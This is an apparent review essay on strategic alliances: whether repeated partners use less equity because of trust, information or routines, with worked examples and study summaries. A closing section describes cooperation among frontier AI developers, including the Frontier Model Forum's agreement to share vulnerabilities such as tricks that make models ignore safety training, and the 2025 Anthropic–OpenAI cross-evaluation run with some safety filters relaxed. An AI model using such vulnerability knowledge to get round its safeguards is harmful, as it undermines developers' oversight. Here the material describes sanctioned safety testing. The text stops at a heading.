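If 80 percent of strangers' projects are safe, strangers set up joint ventures in 30 percent of their alliances. If firms save their risky projects for partners they know, so that only 30 percent of repeated partners' projects are safe, repeated partners set up joint ventures in 38 percent. A researcher who couldn't observe the risk would conclude that repeated partners used more equity, although they used less in both safe and risky projects. This may have happened in Pateli and Lioukas's study of innovation alliances.

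Firms may also do the opposite and return to old partners for small, easy projects. *When do firms enter a repeated partnership?* gives some evidence of this. It reverses Gulati's question by testing which features of an alliance make it more likely that the partners have worked together before. Repeated partnerships were less likely to involve shared equity and covered fewer functions, such as research, production and marketing. They were also more likely to involve a foreign partner, perhaps because a firm finds it harder to check on a stranger in another country.

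In a simple comparison, the odds ratio is always the same whether we compare how often old partners and strangers use equity, or how often equity alliances and other alliances are between old partners. Suppose that 10 of 50 alliances between old partners use equity, as do 60 of 150 alliances between strangers. The odds of equity are 10 to 40 for old partners and 60 to 90 for strangers, so the old partners' odds are 0.375 times as high. In reverse, the odds that the partners are old ones are 10 to 60 among equity alliances and 40 to 90 among the others, and the ratio is again 0.375.

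The 555 alliances are therefore further evidence that repeated partners and contracts go together, but the study can't show which came first. A firm might use only a contract because it knows its partner, or choose a partner it knows because it wants a project that needs only a contract. García-Canal and colleagues found that alliances covering several functions used joint ventures more often, which gives some support to the second possibility. However, they examined contract terms and partner characteristics with a single kind of model, so narrower projects may not account for all of the difference in equity.

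To separate the two explanations, researchers would need pairs of firms that became familiar for reasons unrelated to the risk of their next project. For example, if firm A merged with a company already allied with firm B, A would have a past with B that it had not chosen. Comparing such pairs with pairs that have no shared past would come closer to showing the effect of familiarity itself.

### The firm's other alliances

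Gulati considered the history between two partners as well as the single alliance. Frankort and colleagues also consider the firm's alliances with everyone else. They begin with two biotechnology companies, Interneuron and Vertex, which each formed a research alliance in the late 1990s to work on synthetic drugs. Neither had worked with its new partner before. In both cases the partners had previously formed about twenty contractual alliances and no joint ventures. Yet Interneuron signed a contract, while Vertex set up a joint venture.

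Frankort and colleagues attribute the difference to what the companies were already getting from other partners. Interneuron's existing alliances gave it technology similar to the new partner's, so its existing partners might fear that it would neglect them, demand better terms or let their secrets leak to the new partner. A joint venture would make all three fears worse, because it is a larger commitment than a contract and involves closer sharing of knowledge. Vertex's existing alliances gave it technologies that would work well with the new partner's. Its other partners had less to fear, and a joint venture would help Vertex learn enough to combine the technologies.

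A case study by Mark de Rond shows that these fears are realistic. He followed an alliance between a biotechnology firm he calls Rummidgen and a drug company he calls Plethora. Rummidgen later formed alliances with other drug companies in closely related fields. It asked Plethora for 20 percent more funding to extend their alliance by a year, and Plethora accused it of passing technology from the alliance to others. The alliance's main supporter at Plethora complained, "We don't get the same exclusivity and attention as before". The alliance did not continue beyond its third year.

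Across the 609 alliances, each technology that a firm's existing alliances shared with the new one cut the odds of a joint venture by 48 percent, while each technology that complemented the new one raised them by 79 percent. From a starting chance of 4 percent, that means a fall to about 2 percent or a rise to about 7. The estimate for similar technologies was only just statistically significant, and it narrowly missed significance when the model included both kinds of technology, which is not surprising with so few joint ventures. Frankort and colleagues report consistent results for chemical and pharmaceutical alliances from 2000 to 2019, using industry codes as a rougher measure of similarity.

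This gives A another reason to prefer a contract with B. Suppose A is also developing coatings with firm C. If A and B set up a joint venture for their battery, C may worry that its ideas will reach B, and it may start withholding them. A might choose a contract with B to reassure C, even if it trusted B no more than it would trust a stranger.

A firm's other alliances could even produce Gulati's pattern without any change in trust. Firms that work together again often return to technologies they have used before, so their new projects are more likely to resemble alliances they already have. In Frankort and colleagues' data, alliances with repeated partners overlapped slightly more with the firm's existing alliances, with a correlation of 0.10, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But the estimate for repeated partners was too imprecise to show any effect, whether or not the model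 included the overlap. Researchers could test this explanation in a larger sample with more joint ventures by using the rougher measure based on industry codes.

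## Trust or information? Tests that separate them

A much larger sample than Gulati's could not show why repeated partners sometimes use less equity, because goodwill, information and practice all grow with the number of alliances between two firms.

Researchers have nevertheless used the number of prior alliances to stand for trust, routines and knowledge of the partner. Mellewigt, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Alliance or Acquisition?*, discuss studies of whether a firm forms another alliance with an old partner or buys it outright. Using the same count, Villalonga and McGahan wrote about trust, Wang and Zajac stressed routines, and Vanhaverbeke and colleagues inferred knowledge of the partner's operations and resources. The first two teams found that past alliances encouraged another alliance more than an acquisition, while the third found the opposite.

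To do better, researchers have to measure trust directly, or find cases in which it varies for reasons other than the pair's own history.

### Asking buyers about their suppliers

Gulati and Sytch surveyed buyers at Ford and Chrysler about 143 relationships with suppliers. The buyers rated six statements about each supplier on a seven-point scale, including that it would treat them fairly and that it might profit at their expense. They also reported how many years their company had bought from the supplier and how many months they themselves had dealt with its current sales representative.

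Buyers reported no more trust in suppliers that their company had known for longer, and trust did not rise steadily with personal contact. Gulati and Sytch then looked for a threshold. On their reading, trust stays flat for about the first 25 months of personal contact, then gains about half a point by the 50th month. Their model estimated a fall in trust before the 25th month, which they treated as zero because it just missed statistical significance. If the fall is real, the later gain is only about a quarter of a point. They also tried many possible thresholds before settling on this one, which makes a chance result more likely.

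The lack of any effect from the companies' own history is also weak evidence. About four-fifths of the relationships had lasted more than ten years and only nine had lasted less than five, so the survey provides little evidence about firms that are still getting to know each other. Gulati and Sytch calculated that with 143 relationships they had less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect.

The result gives some support to the trust view, which places trust in relations between people. Even if a company had dealt with a supplier for 17 years, its buyer would still need two years with a new representative before trust began to grow. If buyers relied mainly on the supplier's record, the 17 years should have counted for more. But buyers also learn what a supplier is like by talking to its representative, so personal contact brings information as well as goodwill.

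Two other survey answers give conflicting evidence about calculated reliance. Buyers did not report more trust in suppliers to which their company had informally promised future orders, although those suppliers had more to lose by cheating. But the most consistent predictor of trust was whether the buyer could easily get the part elsewhere. Gulati and Sytch suggest that a supplier without rivals has a strong incentive to exploit a customer that depends on it. If so, the trust buyers reported partly reflected how easily the supplier could exploit them.

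The wording of Gulati and Sytch's survey makes it hard to separate calculated trust from goodwill. One statement was that, "based on past experience", the buyer could rely on the supplier's promises. Williamson would call the buyer's answer an estimate of a probability. A question about goodwill would have to ask whether the supplier would keep a promise that had become expensive to keep, even if nobody would find out it had been broken. Gulati and Sytch accept that they did not separate the two, and call for research that does.

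In *Interorganizational Trust, Governance Choice, and Exchange Performance*, Gulati and Nickerson (2008) concluded that firms that initially had more trust in a partner tended to choose a less formal and cheaper arrangement, and that trust improved performance whichever arrangement they chose. This supports the trust view better than a count of alliances does, because it connects trust itself to the choice of arrangement. Like the other survey, though, it doesn't show whether a firm that rates its partner as trustworthy is reporting goodwill or just a good record.

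Lioukas and Reuer (2015), in *Isolating Trust Outcomes from Exchange Relationships*, found that firms generally learned from prior alliances how a partner was likely to behave, but their trust in the partner's benevolence grew only under narrower conditions.

Better information does not always raise trust, because a firm that started out too hopeful will trust its partner less as it learns more. This may be one reason why trust is only weakly related to the length of a relationship. In their meta-analysis, *Trust Over Time in Exchange Relationships*, Vanneste, Puranam and Kretschmer (2014) found that trust was on average only slightly higher in longer relationships, with large differences between studies. The length of a relationship is therefore a poor proxy for trust, even before considering what kind of trust is involved.

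### Trust between nations

Firms can also trust or distrust partners they have never met. In Eurobarometer surveys between 1970 and 1996, Europeans repeatedly rated how much they trusted people from various countries, from 1 (no trust at all) to 4 (a lot of trust). Swedes gave Danes an average of 3.57, while the British gave the French 2.32.

*In country we trust?* (Kwon, Haleblian and Hagedoorn, 2016) matched these scores with 755 research alliances between firms from different Western European countries. It first subtracted each country's general trust in foreigners, so that a Swedish firm would not count as trusting a partner merely because Swedes trust nearly everyone. Firms from countries that trusted each other more were less likely to set up a joint venture. A one-standard-deviation increase in trust, about a quarter of a point, cut the odds by 18 percent. That would lower a 50 percent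 chance of using equity to about 45 percent.

The researchers controlled for many other differences between countries, including distance, language, religion and patent law. They also checked whether distrustful firms had stayed out of alliances, and found that national trust made no significant difference to which firms allied. But the size of the effect is uncertain. When they added a separate term for each country, the estimate fell to about a quarter of its original size, which would reduce the 18 percent figure to about 5 percent. They also used one-tailed tests, and on two-tailed tests several of their estimates would only just reach or just miss the usual 5 percent significance level.

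The advantage of this design is that national trust doesn't depend on the pair's own routines or old contracts. If it affects the choice of form, then learning to work together can't be the only reason some firms do without equity. The design is less useful for separating trust from information, because a national stereotype may simply be a firm's first guess about a partner.

In the earlier example, A thought that 40 percent of possible partners were opportunists, so it demanded equity from a stranger but accepted a contract after one clean alliance. Suppose A believes this only of firms from one country, and thinks 20 percent of firms from another are opportunists. With a firm from the second country, its expected loss under a contract is $10 million, less than the extra cost of equity, so it accepts a contract from the start. The stereotype affects the form of the alliance at first, but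 the effect disappears once A has some evidence of its own.

Kwon and colleagues similarly found that each further alliance between the same two firms offset more than a third of the effect of national trust. The trust view would also predict this, since a personal relationship should matter more than a stereotype.

Their other results on familiarity are mixed. National trust mattered less when two firms belonged to the same cluster of allied companies, where news of bad behaviour travels fast. This fits the information view, on which a reputation learned second-hand can partly replace a shared past. But firms at the centre of the whole network, which had access to even more news, relied on national trust as much as any others. So did firms that had already worked with other partners from the same country, although a firm that revised its guesses as carefully as A does in the example should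 have learned something about the country's companies from those partners.

Kwon and colleagues' study is also one of the minority that agree with Gulati, because repeated partners in their sample used equity less often. In their first model, each alliance in the previous five years lowered the odds of using equity by about 39 percent.

The Eurobarometer measured ordinary citizens' views of people in general, not the views of the managers who negotiated these alliances. Kwon and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Ertug and others, who studied trust between partners in international joint ventures. That trust varied with the partners' home countries, and again the effect of nationality was weaker between firms that had allied before.

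### Managers judging invented partners

Mellewigt and colleagues used policy capturing, a method that relies on imaginary cases instead of real histories. A researcher varies the features of the cases independently and asks managers what they would do in each. The answers show how much weight the managers give to each feature, even if they could not have said so themselves.

The three features were trust in a former partner, the routines developed with it, and certainty about the value of its resources. In the simplest design, each feature is either high or low, which gives eight possible partners. Real partners with a long history probably score high on all three, so a count of alliances can't separate the features. In the experiment, half of the high-trust partners have poor routines, and half are hard to value. The researcher can therefore compare the four high-trust partners with the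 four low-trust ones, knowing that the two groups are otherwise alike.

All three features could make managers more willing to form another alliance with the former partner, and also more willing to buy it. When managers had to choose, trust made them favour an alliance, and certainty about the partner's value made them favour an acquisition. This makes sense because a company that buys another can give it orders afterwards, so its main worry is paying too much, while a company that forms an alliance depends on a partner that remains free to pursue its own interests. The result may also explain why the studies that counted alliances disagreed. The same number of past alliances would favour new alliances in a sample where they had mostly built trust, and acquisitions in a sample where they had mostly taught firms what their partners were worth.

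This is the cleanest evidence that trust affects how firms organise their dealings, because the design holds routines constant. It doesn't settle the dispute over equity, because the managers chose between an alliance and a takeover, and a joint venture lies between the two. If trust makes a firm less keen to own its partner, it may well make the firm less keen to share ownership too, but the experiment did not test that. The managers were also judging hypothetical deals, with none of their own money or secrets at stake.

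The information view is about whether B will cheat, so certainty about what B's patents and engineers are worth is not the kind of information that matters most in this debate either. Mellewigt and colleagues define trust as a belief that the partner intends to keep its promises and won't serve itself at the firm's expense. A manager who reads that a partner is trustworthy may picture a friendly relationship, or ten projects in a row without cheating. The same method could distinguish these interpretations if a researcher described the partner's record, the future business it would lose by cheating and the personal goodwill between the two firms as separate features, and asked managers to choose between a joint venture and a contract.

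### Histories that include conflict

A count of past alliances also doesn't distinguish those that went well from those that went badly. Lumineau and Oxley (2008), in *Working Together and Working It Out*, an early draft of their study, could make this distinction because a French law firm gave Lumineau access to its files. They examined files of up to 5,000 pages on 102 disputes over supply, distribution and similar contracts, all serious enough for one side to have hired lawyers.

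In 33 of the disputes, the two firms had worked together before. The researchers rated the comments in the files on that earlier relationship. The comments were favourable in 17 cases, mentioning flexibility or solidarity, for example, and hostile in 13. The other 3 files contained no opinion. So about four in ten of the relationships that could be rated were bad. A sample of lawsuits and near-lawsuits is bound to exaggerate that share, but it does show that firms go back to partners they have had trouble with, perhaps because they misjudged the partner or have no other source for what it makes.

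Lumineau and Oxley examined whether the firms went to court or settled privately. Going to court is expensive, so both sides usually gain by settling. Suppose a supplier claims $1 million, and a trial would cost each side $100,000. If both think the supplier has a 50 percent chance of winning, the supplier expects to net $400,000 from a trial and the customer expects to lose $600,000. Both would prefer any settlement between those figures to a trial. But if the supplier thinks its chance is 80 percent while the customer still thinks it is 50 percent, the supplier expects to net $700,000, which is more than the customer will pay, so they go to court. Partners that know each other well should disagree less about the facts, and so should settle more often even if they feel no goodwill.

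In the files, a shared past alone made no significant difference to whether firms settled. Firms with a good history were more likely to settle than strangers were. Firms with a bad history were not, and if anything were slightly more likely to end up in court.

This counts against one calculation-based account of repeated dealing, in which partners that have invested in working together have something to preserve, so even unhappy ones should settle more often than strangers. The sociological account fits better, since people who feel betrayed by someone close to them may want revenge. Lumineau and Oxley quote a clothing executive who told the sociologist Brian Uzzi that a friend who is cheated in this way will "stay in business just long enough to get even".

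The result does not rule out the information view, because past dealings also give a firm evidence of how its partner will behave. A firm may settle with a partner that has been flexible before because it expects flexibility again, and may rely on the judge when the partner's record is bad.

Two features of the files weaken the evidence. The comments on the past date from the beginning of the dispute, when a firm already preparing to sue had reason to remember its opponent unkindly, so the bad memories may be a result of the quarrel and not a cause of the lawsuit. The files also leave out every quarrel that the partners resolved before calling a lawyer. Suppose strangers and old partners each have 100 quarrels. Strangers resolve 50 themselves and take 20 of the other 50 to court. Old partners resolve 80 themselves and take 8 of the other 20 to court. In the law firm's files, 40 percent of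 disputes would end in court for both groups, although old partners are less than half as likely to sue over a quarrel.

*Let's Work It Out (or We'll See You in Court)* (Lumineau and Oxley, 2012), the published version of the study, measures history by the length of the relationship. The effect of time depended on whether the firms had developed norms of cooperation. Without them, longer relationships were more likely to end in court. That is hard to explain if time only brings information, because partners who know more about each other should be better at predicting what a judge would decide. It also doesn't fit the idea that firms weed out bad partners over time. Something in the relationship itself must have deteriorated or never developed.

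The published study also found that firms expecting to do more business together were more likely to settle privately, as the information view predicts. Cooperation mattered in the same set of disputes, so the two effects may well operate together. But these were mostly buyers and suppliers deciding whether to sue, and a firm that would settle a dispute with an old partner might still want shares before handing over a secret.

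### A test that would decide it

Goodwill and a good record are hard to separate because a partner earns both by behaving well. Researchers can separate them when the engineers and managers who ran the earlier alliance leave a firm, because the firm loses their friendships but keeps its files on its partner.

A researcher could take pairs of firms that have allied before and compare those where the people who ran the earlier alliance have left with those where they have stayed. If goodwill between those people had replaced equity, the pairs that lost them should go back to using about as much equity as firms that have never allied. If one firm had instead relied on its partner's record or fear of losing business, the departures should matter little. The people would need to have left for unrelated reasons, such as retirement or a company-wide reorganisation, because firms also move staff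 when an alliance goes badly.

The survey of carmakers makes the trust view's prediction plausible, since the buyers' trust depended more on their contact with the current representative than on their company's history. But the engineers would also take with them some knowledge of B that was never in A's files, so more equity after their departure could reflect lost information rather than lost trust. Two other events would help to check this, because they change what A knows or what B has to lose without affecting the friendships.

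| Event before the next alliance | Trust view | Information view | Learning view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people who ran the earlier alliance leave | More equity | Little change | Little change |
| A learns that B cheated another firm | A little more equity | Much more equity | Little change |
| B announces that it will leave the industry afterwards | Little change | More equity, if A relied on B's future business | Little change |

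If equity rose only after staff left, goodwill would be the best explanation. If it rose only after the other two events, A must have been calculating. Under the learning view, the partners would keep the form they know through all three events, so a change of form after any of them would count against that view.

If 20 percent of the pairs that kept their people used equity, compared with 35 percent of those that lost them, the study would need about 135 alliances in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. The harder part would be finding out who ran the alliances. Databases compiled from news reports are unlikely to record that, so the researcher would need the firms' own papers or a source like the law firm that opened its files to Lumineau.

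## Do alliances between familiar partners turn out better?

If A and B sign a contract for the coating project instead of founding a joint venture, they are assuming that three years of safety tests protect A about as well as a shared board would. If they are right, old partners under a contract should do at least as well as strangers who own a joint venture together. Few researchers have made that comparison. Most have compared firms that share a past with firms that don't, whatever protection they use. Those results can show whether familiarity helps or hurts, but not whether a firm was right to give up a safeguard.

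Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal list 14 studies of prior ties and performance. Two of these, by Al-Laham and colleagues and by Zaheer and colleagues, concern firms that buy a former partner. Seven of the other 12 found that familiar partners did better: Saxton; Lui and Ngo; Kim and Song; Petruzzelli; Poppo and colleagues; Zollo, Reuer and Singh, in *Interorganizational Routines and Performance in Strategic Alliances*; and Gulati, Lavie and Singh (2009), in *The nature of partnering experience and the gains from alliances*. Studies by Pangarkar, by Hoang and Rothaermel, and by Hsieh and Rodrigues found no clear effect. Two found that familiar partners did worse: Park and Kim's, and Goerzen's *Alliance networks and firm performance* (2007).

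| Study | Sample | Measure of success | Familiar partners did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxton, 1997 | 98 alliances formed in 1993 | Satisfaction | Better |
| Zollo and colleagues, 2002 | 145 biotechnology agreements | Satisfaction | Better |
| Lui and Ngo, 2004 | 283 partnerships of architects and contractors in Hong Kong | Satisfaction | Better |
| Kim and Song, 2007 | 2,952 pharmaceutical alliances, 1988–1995 | Joint inventions | Better |
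| Gulati and colleagues, 2009 | 628 joint ventures among Fortune 300 firms, 1987–1996 | Stock-market response | Better |
| Petruzzelli, 2011 | 796 joint patents of universities and firms | Value of the invention | Better |
| Poppo and colleagues, 2015 | 211 buyer–supplier relationships in China | Satisfaction | Better |
| Pangarkar, 2003 | 83 biotechnology alliances that ended by 1996 | Duration | No clear effect |
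| Hoang and Rothaermel, 2005 | 292 alliances of drug and biotechnology firms | Completed drug projects | No clear effect |
| Hsieh and Rodrigues, 2014 | 71 international joint ventures in Taiwan | Satisfaction | No clear effect |
| Park and Kim, 1997 | 158 electronics joint ventures, 1979–1988 | Stock-market response | Worse |
| Goerzen, 2007 | Equity alliances of 580 Japanese multinationals | Financial results | Worse |

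Four of the seven favourable studies measured success by satisfaction. A manager who likes the partner's people may call an alliance a success even if it earns little. Satisfaction may also lead to trust, rather than the other way round. Mohr and Puck, whom Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal cite, tested both directions and found that good performance raised trust but that trust had no significant effect on performance.

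In the four studies of the drug industry, the results depended on the measure of success. Familiar partners were more satisfied and produced more joint inventions, but they were no more likely to complete a drug project, and their alliances lasted no longer. Four studies are too few to establish a pattern, though a shared past could plausibly help teams get along and produce ideas without making the drugs more likely to work.

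### Biotechnology agreements with and without equity

Zollo, Reuer and Singh come closest to testing whether familiarity can replace equity. They surveyed 81 biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms about 145 agreements, measuring how far each alliance had added to the firm's knowledge, opened new opportunities for growth and met the firm's strategic aims. Experience with the same partner was associated with better results, but experience with the same technology or with alliances in general was not. The benefit of knowing the partner was larger in alliances without equity.

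Familiarity helped most where equity was missing, which fits the idea that the two are substitutes. But A can't tell from this which form to choose. Suppose, with invented scores on a seven-point scale, that strangers score 4.5 with equity and 4.0 without it, and that familiarity adds 0.2 points with equity and 0.8 without. Old partners then score 4.7 with equity and 4.8 under a contract, so A should sign the contract. Now suppose that strangers without equity score only 3.5. Familiarity still adds 0.8 points, but old partners under a contract reach just 4.3, below the 4.7 they score with equity. A researcher would find in both cases that familiarity matters more without equity, but A would be right to give up equity only in the first.

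Zollo and colleagues attribute their result to the routines that repeated partners develop. The result would look much the same if the firms had come to trust each other, or if the partners that ally again are mostly those that worked well together the first time, which seems likely. Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal note that studies of performance rarely correct for this selection.

### What investors expect

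Park and Kim, like Gulati and colleagues, used event studies, which measure how share prices respond to an announcement. Suppose the market rises 1 percent in the days around the news of a joint venture, and firm A's shares would normally rise by the same amount. If they rise 1.5 percent instead, the extra half a percentage point is called an abnormal return. If A is worth $4 billion, that is $20 million, the market's estimate of what the venture adds to A's value.

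Previous ties between partners were associated with lower returns in Park and Kim's study of 158 electronics ventures, but with higher returns in the 628 ventures that Gulati and colleagues studied. Gulati and colleagues had proposed that experience with the same partner would be more beneficial than general alliance experience, though they expected the size of the benefit to depend on the circumstances. The samples come from different industries and mostly from different years, and either difference could explain the opposite results.

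Event studies may also understate the value of alliances between old partners. If A and B have worked together for years, investors may already think a joint venture between them is 80 percent likely. If the venture is worth $20 million to A, the share price already includes $16 million of that, and the announcement adds only $4 million. A surprise venture of the same value with a stranger would add the full $20 million. This effect could explain part of Park and Kim's result. It makes Gulati and colleagues' result more impressive, because they found a gain for familiar partners in spite of it.

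However, every alliance in both samples was a joint venture, so the studies can show whether investors valued a shared past between partners that kept their equity, but not between partners that had given it up. The higher returns in the larger sample suggest that familiarity adds something that ownership doesn't, perhaps practice at working together.

### Firms that keep going back

Goerzen compared multinationals rather than individual alliances, and found that those more inclined to form equity alliances with the same partners again had worse economic results. Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal report that the harm appeared where technology was uncertain.

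A comparison of companies can't show that the repeated alliances themselves did badly. A firm in trouble may return to old partners because few new ones want to work with it, in which case its poor results would be a cause of the repetition. Goerzen's result could also fit the trust view. His firms went on sharing ownership with partners they already knew, and Sampson's earlier work on misaligned alliances suggests that too much ownership does more harm than too little. Perhaps their results suffered because they kept protection they no longer needed. But his result doesn't favour that explanation over the simpler one, that the firms would have done better with new partners.

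### How familiarity can hurt

**Redundant knowledge.** Suppose firm B knows 80 useful techniques that firm A doesn't, and each alliance between them teaches A half of those it still lacks. The first alliance teaches A 40 techniques, the second 20 and the third 10. Firm C, a stranger, also knows 80 techniques that are new to A, but the effort of getting used to C would offset the value of 15 of them. A's second project would bring it 20 techniques with B or the equivalent of 25 with C, so A should switch to C even though B is easier to work with. If B had invented 20 new techniques since the first alliance, it would have 60 to offer, and A would gain 30 by staying.

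In a separate 1995 paper on 166 companies, Gulati found that the chance of a new alliance between two firms rose with the number of their earlier alliances up to a point, then fell. Firms seem to behave as if repeated alliances with the same partner eventually bring less benefit. Gulati suggested that they also feared becoming too dependent on one partner.

Partners that work together for a long time may become too alike. Sampson, in *R&D Alliances and Firm Performance*, studied 463 research alliances in telecommunications equipment. Alliances contributed far more to innovation when the partners' technologies differed moderately than when they differed very little or a great deal. A shared past could therefore help firms whose technologies were very different at first, by bringing them closer, and harm firms whose technologies were already similar.

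Sampson also found that joint ventures improved the results of alliances between partners with very different technologies. Familiar partners whose technologies have become more similar may therefore benefit less from a joint venture, regardless of how much they trust each other.

A firm can stay loyal to a partner that is no longer useful to it. Close ties help up to a limit, but a firm that relies too heavily on a few familiar partners loses touch with new ideas and finds it harder to adapt. Uzzi called this the paradox of embeddedness. Suppose the battery industry turns to a new chemistry that B doesn't understand. A's managers may stay with B because they like its engineers, because A always asks B first, or because a stranger seems risky. Li and Rowley found similar habits in how American investment banks chose partners, and Martínez-Noya and colleagues suspect that risk aversion plays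 a part.

This drawback mainly affects firms with real goodwill trust, since a firm that relied on B only by calculation would leave when B had nothing more to offer. Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal similarly advise firms to end alliances once the partners have nothing left to learn or one is learning much more than the other. But if B expects A to leave as soon as A has learned enough, B has less future business to lose and so less reason not to cheat. In the earlier example, B became willing to cheat when the yearly chance that the relationship would end rose from one in five to one in four.

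A firm that trusts its partner checks on it less, which leaves more room for betrayal, as in Granovetter's example of the embezzler. Familiarity also makes theft easier, because a partner that has learned the firm's methods can use any knowledge that leaks. Martínez-Noya and colleagues found in 2013 that intangible investments in a relationship made alliances less effective when the risk of leaks was high. A firm that notices this risk may also share less, which hurts the project.

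An average can hide such losses. Suppose 100 pairs of old partners drop some of their safeguards. In 98 of them, the work goes a little more smoothly, which raises each firm's satisfaction from 5 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale and earns it an extra $1 million. In the other two, the partner steals a secret, satisfaction falls to 1, and each firm loses $100 million. Average satisfaction rises to 5.41, but the firms lose $102 million in total. A survey of 145 agreements would contain about three such thefts, and researchers could easily conclude from it that lighter protection had helped.

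### When a whole industry learns to ally

The studies so far examine whether a pair of firms benefits from its own history together. Frankort (2013), in *Open Innovation Norms and Knowledge Transfer in Interfirm Technology Alliances*, asked whether a whole industry can gain a similar benefit. He studied technology alliances in American information technology between 1980 and 1999, using 1,888 yearly observations of pairs of firms. New technology alliances in the industry rose from a few dozen a year in the early 1980s to several hundred in the 1990s. He took this growth as a sign that firms increasingly expected each other to cooperate.

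To measure how much knowledge passed between partners, Frankort compared the fields in which they sought patents the following year. If A applies for 8 patents on coatings and 6 on cells, and B for none on coatings and 10 on cells, the overlap is

(8 × 0 + 6 × 10) / (√(8² + 6²) × √(0² + 10²)) = 60 / 100 = 0.6

If B's applications later change to 6 on coatings and 8 on cells while A's stay the same, the overlap rises to 0.96. The measure ranges from 0, when the firms have no field in common, to 1, when they spread their patents across fields in the same proportions.

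Over the whole period, partners in joint ventures overlapped more than partners in contractual alliances, by about 0.13. As alliances became common, overlap rose between contractual partners but showed no clear change between joint venture partners. The gap narrowed most clearly in software alliances with two partners. Frankort estimates that in these alliances, a joint venture transferred more than 5.5 times as much knowledge as a contract in 1980, but only about 1.2 times as much in 1999.

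He attributes this to reputation. When every firm needs partners, a firm known for cheating loses more, and the news reaches more of the firms it might want to work with. Joint ventures gain less from this because their boards and shared profits already discourage cheating. In the earlier example, B could gain $30 million by cheating A but would lose $24 million in business with A, so it cheated unless it also had a $6 million stake to lose. If three other firms heard about the theft and each withdrew business worth $2 million to B, B would lose $30 million even without a stake.

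Frankort compared each pair of firms with itself over time and controlled for the number of past and current alliances between them, so the gain doesn't seem to come from the partners' own history. Norms shared across an industry may partly substitute for that history, and a firm might safely sign a contract with a stranger whose record is easy to check. Robinson and Stuart, whom he cites, similarly found that partners closer together in their industry's network of alliances used less equity.

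He found no clear shift in alliances with three or more partners. He argues that members of a group already watch each other, so an industry's norms add less. Personal give and take may be weaker in groups, though. In 2003, García-Canal, Valdés-Llaneza and Ariño found that the effort partners put into their relationship helped two-firm joint ventures more than larger ones.

Frankort acknowledges that the number of alliances is a rough measure of cooperative norms, because other things changed over the same 20 years. He looked for the effect in separate parts of the industry and found it in software and, less certainly, in microelectronics, the two fields where he thought cooperative norms had spread furthest. But he notes that patent rights grew stronger especially in those fields. Stronger patents also make contracts safer, so they could have produced the same result without any change in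 norms.

Patent overlap also doesn't show whether a firm meant to share what its partner learned. If B copied A's coating process without permission and patented variations on it, their patent overlap would rise, and the theft would count as successful knowledge transfer.

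## What frontier AI developers have done together, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have often appeared together in public since 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have signed most of the same documents, usually alongside Google, Microsoft and Meta. On most of these occasions, each company was promising something to a government and had no dealings with the others. Counting them as Gulati counted alliances would therefore overstate the history between OpenAI and Anthropic.

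Two companies can each promise the White House to test their models without having to deal with each other. They form no friendships, learn nothing about each other's conduct and develop no routines from the promise alone, so on all three views it should not change how they protect themselves later. Even direct dealings teach a company little about its partner's honesty unless the partner had a chance to cheat. The relevant facts about each tie are therefore who promised what to whom, whether the companies repeated the arrangement and what the consequences of a breach would be. The most important fact is what each company gave a rival that the rival could misuse and could not have got as an ordinary customer.

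### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House to test their models before release, let outsiders test them too, and share information about risks with each other and with governments. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, made similar commitments that September. According to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*, a company that broke its commitments would face no punishment.

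At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further, each promising to publish a safety framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. A company that feared losing a race would greatly value a rival's promise to hold back. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them, and its rivals gained no right to check.

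Developers have given governments more access than these promises required. Government institutes in the United States and Britain tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release on 5 December 2024. According to NIST, the American standards agency, they had access for a limited period and gave OpenAI their findings before the release. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models the following summer, it had access only to those already on sale.

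Some later arrangements are harder to code because their terms are secret. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that on 4 August 2026 the White House went through a framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but would not release the document. The voluntary framework covers government vetting of models before release, so it is another tie between each company and the state.

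### The Frontier Model Forum

One of the July 2023 commitments was to set up or join a forum for sharing information. Within a week, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta later joined. Unlike the commitments, the Forum is an alliance in the ordinary sense, because its members pool money and expertise for a shared purpose.

The founders' joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, set out plans to improve technical evaluations and build a public library of solutions. Anthropic's summary lists four aims: safety research, best practices, sharing knowledge with policymakers and academics, and using AI on large social problems. Members could do nearly all of this without sharing secrets with each other. For example, anything a company adds to a public library is as visible to outsiders as it is to other members.

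The Forum gives the companies' staff a reason to meet regularly, and some of them may now confide in each other. Outsiders can't tell how many do, or whether this has changed how the companies treat each other.

In March 2025 the Forum said that its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities specific to frontier models. If a developer warns its rivals about a trick that makes its model ignore its safety training, they can protect their own models, but one of them could also leak the flaw to a journalist or mention it to a customer choosing between the two. The agreement shows that the members were willing to promise this kind of candour, but they have not published details of what they tell each other, so it is unclear how much they have shared.

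### Testing each other's models

The clearest case of two developers dealing directly with each other is the evaluation exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI. In June and early July 2025, each ran safety tests built for its own models on the other's models. Both published their results on 27 August, Anthropic in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) and OpenAI in its own report (OpenAI, 2025). Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* called the exchange a rare moment of collaboration between rivals.

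Anthropic tested four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All the models were already public, and the testers used them through an API, a paid connection open to any software developer. Each company also relaxed some of the filters outside its models that block dangerous requests or replies, which ordinary customers could not have had done, because the filters would have interfered with the tests.

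#### What OpenAI found

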